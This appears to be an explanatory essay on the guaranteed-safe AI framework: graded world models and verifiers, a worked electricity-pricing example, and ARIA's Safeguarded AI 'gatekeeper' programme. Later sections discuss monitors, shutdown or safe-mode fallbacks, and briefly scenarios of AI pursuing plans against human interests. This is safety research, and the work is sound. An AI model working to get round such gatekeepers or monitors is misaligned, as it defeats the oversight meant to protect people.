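Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities attached, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. A model can represent Knightian uncertainty by returning a set of probability distributions after each action. This approach combines worst-case and population-level guarantees, as did the insulin analyses that had known distributions for meals but only ranges for other quantities.

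### Grades of world model and verifier

The framework grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | An AI system that has passed some tests |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A language model that imitates people, such as Centaur |
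| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people have proposed | A program that proposes theories of consumer behaviour |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The Bergman minimal model |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics | None for a human body |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A price limit that software enforces whatever customers do |

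The paper places handmade models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high for the Bergman model, which is handmade but not derived from physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels cover ordinary testing and fuzzing, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system fail. The search that found eight kinds of undesirable behaviour in artificial pancreas software was of this type. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. A level 8 verifier also shows how much remains uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 requires a correct upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

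Population guarantees don't fit this scale well, because they limit the failure rate only with a stated confidence. The paper discusses them as empirical tests, using the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The zero-failure bound gives only 63% confidence in this claim, and reaching 95% would take about three million miles without a failure. The paper also notes that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so the old test results may no longer apply, however many miles they cover.

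### Listing what people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to understand and highly accurate, because a model that accurate would itself amount to a human-level AI system. They suggest a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour on the list. A single guarantee can also combine a rigorous model of the system's sensors with a weaker model of its users.

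The specification needs a definition of harm, and the paper offers one as a starting point. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a high electricity price leaves a household cold, and the default is a normal evening. If the only alternative was a blackout, which would have been worse for the household, the price did no harm. If the model also includes paying factories to shut down for an hour, the price caused harm. The result depends on which alternatives the modeller included, so a harmful system can pass if the list is incomplete.

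### An AI system that sets electricity prices

Imagine that an AI system sets the electricity price in a region and has to cut demand by 10% during evening peaks so that the grid doesn't overload. According to its world model, demand falls by $e$ per cent for each 1% rise in price, and $e$ lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A price rise of $r$ per cent cuts demand by $e\times r$ per cent, so the worst case is the weakest response:

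$$0.1\times r\ \ge\ 10,\qquad\text{which gives } r\ge 100.$$

Doubling the price meets the target for every response in the range. If the lower end of the range is zero, no price can be guaranteed to meet the target, because people may not react at all.

Caution meant a smaller dose for insulin, but here it means a larger price rise, because the system has to allow for people who barely respond. If the true response is 0.3, a rise of 33% would have been enough, rather than a doubling. The cost also falls on the wrong people. At the doubled price, a household with a response of 0.5 halves its use and pays the same as before, while a household with a response of 0.1 pays 80% more.

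The result depends on the model's form as well as its range. In another common model, the effect of each 1% price rise compounds, so doubling the price multiplies demand by $2^{-0.1}=0.933$, a cut of only 6.7%. A 10% cut would require a price almost 2.9 times the normal level. The two models are hard to distinguish using data from small price changes, because after a 10% rise one predicts a cut of 1% and the other 0.95%.

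A population guarantee can still hold if people sometimes don't respond to price at all, as long as this is rare. Suppose their response is at least 0.2 on 95% of peak evenings, between 0.1 and 0.2 on another 4%, and zero on the remaining 1%. Raising the price by 50% then meets the target on at least 95% of evenings, and doubling it meets the target on 99%, but no price works on the remaining 1%.

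To support such a claim with data at 95% confidence, an analyst needs 59 randomly chosen evenings without a failure to claim success on at least 95% of evenings, and 299 to claim 99%. If each winter has 20 peak evenings, the first claim takes about three winters of data and the second about 15. In 15 years, households will replace their heating, buy electric cars and get used to the price changes, so results from the first evenings may be a poor guide to the last.

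Testing more households helps establish the average response on the test evening. Suppose the standard deviation of peak demand across households equals its average, and the doubled price really cuts demand by 12%. Comparing households at the doubled price with others at the normal price then requires over 10,000 households in each group for an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cut was at least 10%. Testing more households doesn't replace testing on more evenings, because a cold spell changes every household's demand at once.

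### Promises that hold whatever people do

The easiest way to deal with unpredictable people is to choose a specification that doesn't mention their responses. For example, a verifier could prove that the pricing software never charges more than twice the normal price, whatever its input. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar goals they consider achievable soon, such as DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places.

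These guarantees can be very strong, but they cover only the system's actions, not the consequences. A price limit doesn't ensure that demand falls or that everyone can afford to heat their home at the permitted price. The proof about logging in doesn't cover cases where an employee gives their password to a caller.

Tightening the specification can prevent more harm, but eventually it leaves the system unable to act. For example, a specification could rule out all harm from price changes by forbidding them. The grid operator can also guarantee a 10% cut without modelling behaviour by disconnecting enough customers, but the pricing system was supposed to prevent that kind of event.

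### Allowing for a wide range of responses

If the specification has to mention people's responses, the designer can widen the range of assumed responses until it almost certainly contains the true one. But in the linear model, the price rise needed for a 10% cut grows quickly as the lower end of that range approaches zero.

| Weakest response in the range | Price rise needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
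| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 200% |
| 0.01 | 1,000% |
| 0 | no price is enough |

A second condition can make the guarantee impossible much earlier. If the price may rise by at most 60%, the weakest response must be at least 0.17, so the original range of 0.1 to 0.5 is already too wide.

When the verifier finds no policy to certify, this method's failure is at least visible. A range that looks wide but leaves out the true response is more dangerous. In the persuasion experiments, for example, a range that covered every measured human persuader would have excluded the AI systems.

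Institutions tend to make the range of possible responses too wide for a useful guarantee. A legislature that can pass any law could cap the electricity price at its normal level, and no pricing policy would meet the target under that cap. The designer can exclude such a law from the range, but the guarantee then holds only as long as the legislature doesn't pass one. Someone has to judge how likely that is, and the proof provides no basis for that judgement.

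### Weighing many hypotheses

An analyst who finds the full range too pessimistic can weight each hypothesis about people and adjust the weights as data arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this Bayesian approach as a way to learn world models that don't become overconfident in new situations. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has explained it in more detail.

Suppose the analyst considers three hypotheses about how often doubling the price fails to cut demand by 10%, and doubling it then succeeds on 39 evenings in a row. After each success, the analyst multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of success under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

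| Hypothesis | Failures | Starting weight | Weight after 39 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 1% of evenings | 50% | 97.9% |
| Moderate response | 10% of evenings | 45% | 2.1% |
| Weak response | 50% of evenings | 5% | practically 0 |

The weighted average of the failure rates is now 1.2%. This average can be far too low if the moderate hypothesis is the true one. A more cautious analyst takes the highest failure rate among all hypotheses that are still plausible, and a general result provides a rule for dropping the others. If the true hypothesis is on the list, then

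$$\Pr\big(\text{its weight ever falls below } \delta\times\text{its starting weight}\big)\ \le\ \delta.$$

The true hypothesis's starting weight divided by its current weight has an expected value of at most 1, so this ratio rarely becomes large. With $\delta=5\%$, the analyst can drop the moderate hypothesis once its weight is below 2.25%. This happens after the 39th success, and the limit on the failure rate then falls from 10% to 1%, at 95% confidence.

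The zero-failure bound for 39 evenings is 7.4%. The Bayesian limit is so much lower because the analyst has assumed that the failure rate is exactly 1%, 10% or 50%. If it is actually 2%, the chance of 39 successes in a row is 45%, so the analyst would wrongly claim a limit of 1% much more often than the promised 5%. Adding hypotheses reduces this problem, but one of them has to be close enough to the truth, and people may respond in a way nobody has thought of.

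The method has the opposite problem with rare events. Suppose two hypotheses agree about ordinary evenings but differ about what people do in the second week of a severe cold spell. Ordinary evenings, however many there are, don't change the hypotheses' relative weights, so the cautious analyst can't drop the worse one and has to forbid any action that would be unsafe if it were true, possibly for decades.

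Calculating exact weights is also infeasible for large sets of hypotheses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using neural networks or sampling methods that approach the correct weights as computing power increases. The weights can still be wrong after a finite amount of computing, so the limit on harm is only an estimate.

### Small steps with monitoring

The designer can also certify the system for only a limited period at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that when the period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system takes over if the monitor finds any.

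In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) goes further and proposes that the system keep correcting its world model and recalculating its guarantee while it operates. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, even though the model has hardly any data from that route and doesn't include the forklifts there. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. The paper presents a research agenda and reports no experiments.

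An operator can limit the harm from a change in electricity prices by running a short trial, even if it can't predict how households will behave. Suppose the normal price is 30 pence per kilowatt-hour, a trial raises it by 50% on 20 evenings, and the main fuse prevents a household from using more than 30 kilowatt-hours per peak. The trial can't cost any household more than £90 extra. The operator learns within minutes whether demand has fallen and can raise the price in small steps.

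The £90 limit holds for one trial, and the risk grows if the operator keeps renewing the trial. If each month carries a 1% risk of serious failure, the risk of at least one such failure over five years is 45%. Some harms also appear too late for the monitor to catch. A smart meter shows demand immediately, but debts and illness from cold homes may take months to show up in any data.

A small trial may not reveal what happens at full scale either. A higher price for ten million households might make the national news or lead to a new law, which wouldn't happen in a trial with a few hundred. Some actions also can't be undone. The bank supervisor can stop publishing forecasts after one starts a run, but the depositors have already withdrawn their money. Monitoring works best where people's responses are quick to measure and easy to reverse.

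### Is the world model the weak point?

A proof checker can be small enough for experts to examine line by line, but it will accept a correct proof even if the world model is false. Critics of the framework therefore have reason to focus on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. Delgrange makes a similar criticism of existing methods for verifying learning systems, which either need an accurate model or full knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't scale to large problems. These methods therefore fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees would be most useful.

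The objection is strongest for people and institutions. The best predictions for individual families explained at most about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, and a central bank can't be sampled. Proofs also don't remove the need to trust someone's judgement. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for the UK research programme of the same name, acknowledges that as proofs grow in scale, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

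Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step per day and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1%, this lower bound is 69% over a year. The formula is correct but needs a value for $\epsilon$. Engineers can measure a sensor's error rate, but nobody has a reliable limit on how often a model of a whole society will be wrong after a new policy.

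Their second reply concerns the most feared scenarios, in which an AI system carries out complicated plans against human interests. They argue that if such plans can work reliably, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate world model to be possible. This has some force against the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle. But a guarantee has to rule out every way of doing harm, which is harder than finding one plan that works. To guarantee against fraud, for example, a verifier would have to show that none of thousands of people will be deceived, when a fraudster needs to find only one who will. A system can also do harm without predicting anything well, for example by setting electricity prices badly.

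The third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can in other safety-critical industries. This is the most convincing reply. It shows why developers should write their assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will ever be good enough for a guarantee about people. People may also trust a precise figure from a poor model more than an admission of ignorance.

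The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, people and institutions, unlike steel, can change their behaviour in response to a new theory about them.

If the world model is too difficult, developers could instead try to make the system's policy understandable and prove its safety directly. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which route is easier in a given field. A policy can be more complex than the world model, just as a good chess strategy is more complex than the rules of chess. When the system deals with people, the policy may be the simpler of the two. A pricing rule, for example, can fit in one line of code. But no one can write down the rules by which millions of customers will respond to it, so even a perfect understanding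 of the pricing rule doesn't reveal its effects on them.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the programme. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an advanced AI act only after verifying its proposals. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that this could work in business and safety-critical settings, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. ARIA named energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications.

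The agency planned two phases of application projects, with £5.4 million for the first and £8.4 million for the second, according to its call for proposals (ARIA, 2024). Nine teams joined the first phase, with projects in infrastructure, healthcare and other sectors (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

The programme then changed course because AI progressed faster than its leaders had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the planned development of specialised AI models because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million for the specialised models to general tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

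Later, the agency also dropped the second phase of applications, although the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available, which the original plan assumed would not happen. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as programme director, adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

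The revised plan of May 2026 concentrates on cybersecurity. In late 2026, ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. More teams can apply through a rolling call to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then tries to break it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

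Cybersecurity suits formal proof because the verifier doesn't have to predict what an attacker will do. A proof can show that no input within a stated threat model will break the software. In an earlier US programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The guarantee holds whatever people do within the threat model, but it doesn't cover attackers who get in by deceiving an employee.

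None of the projects that ARIA describes in its programme documents certifies an AI system's effects on people. Such work may still exist, because ARIA gives little more than titles for many of its theory projects. According to ARIA, six other teams from economics, law, philosophy and related fields study how specifications and verification can fit with social values and governance. Their work could help society choose a specification, which is a different task from predicting whether a system will meet it.

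The closest application is a first-phase project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the supply chains work. Companies and their staff are part of these supply chains, but the models don't guarantee how they will respond to an AI system's decisions.

Ammann lists epidemiology and macroeconomics among possible later applications. The plan suggests that verifiers may have to check such scientific models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can find assumptions that contradict each other, but it would have passed the equation that led the central bank to expect lower unemployment from higher inflation.
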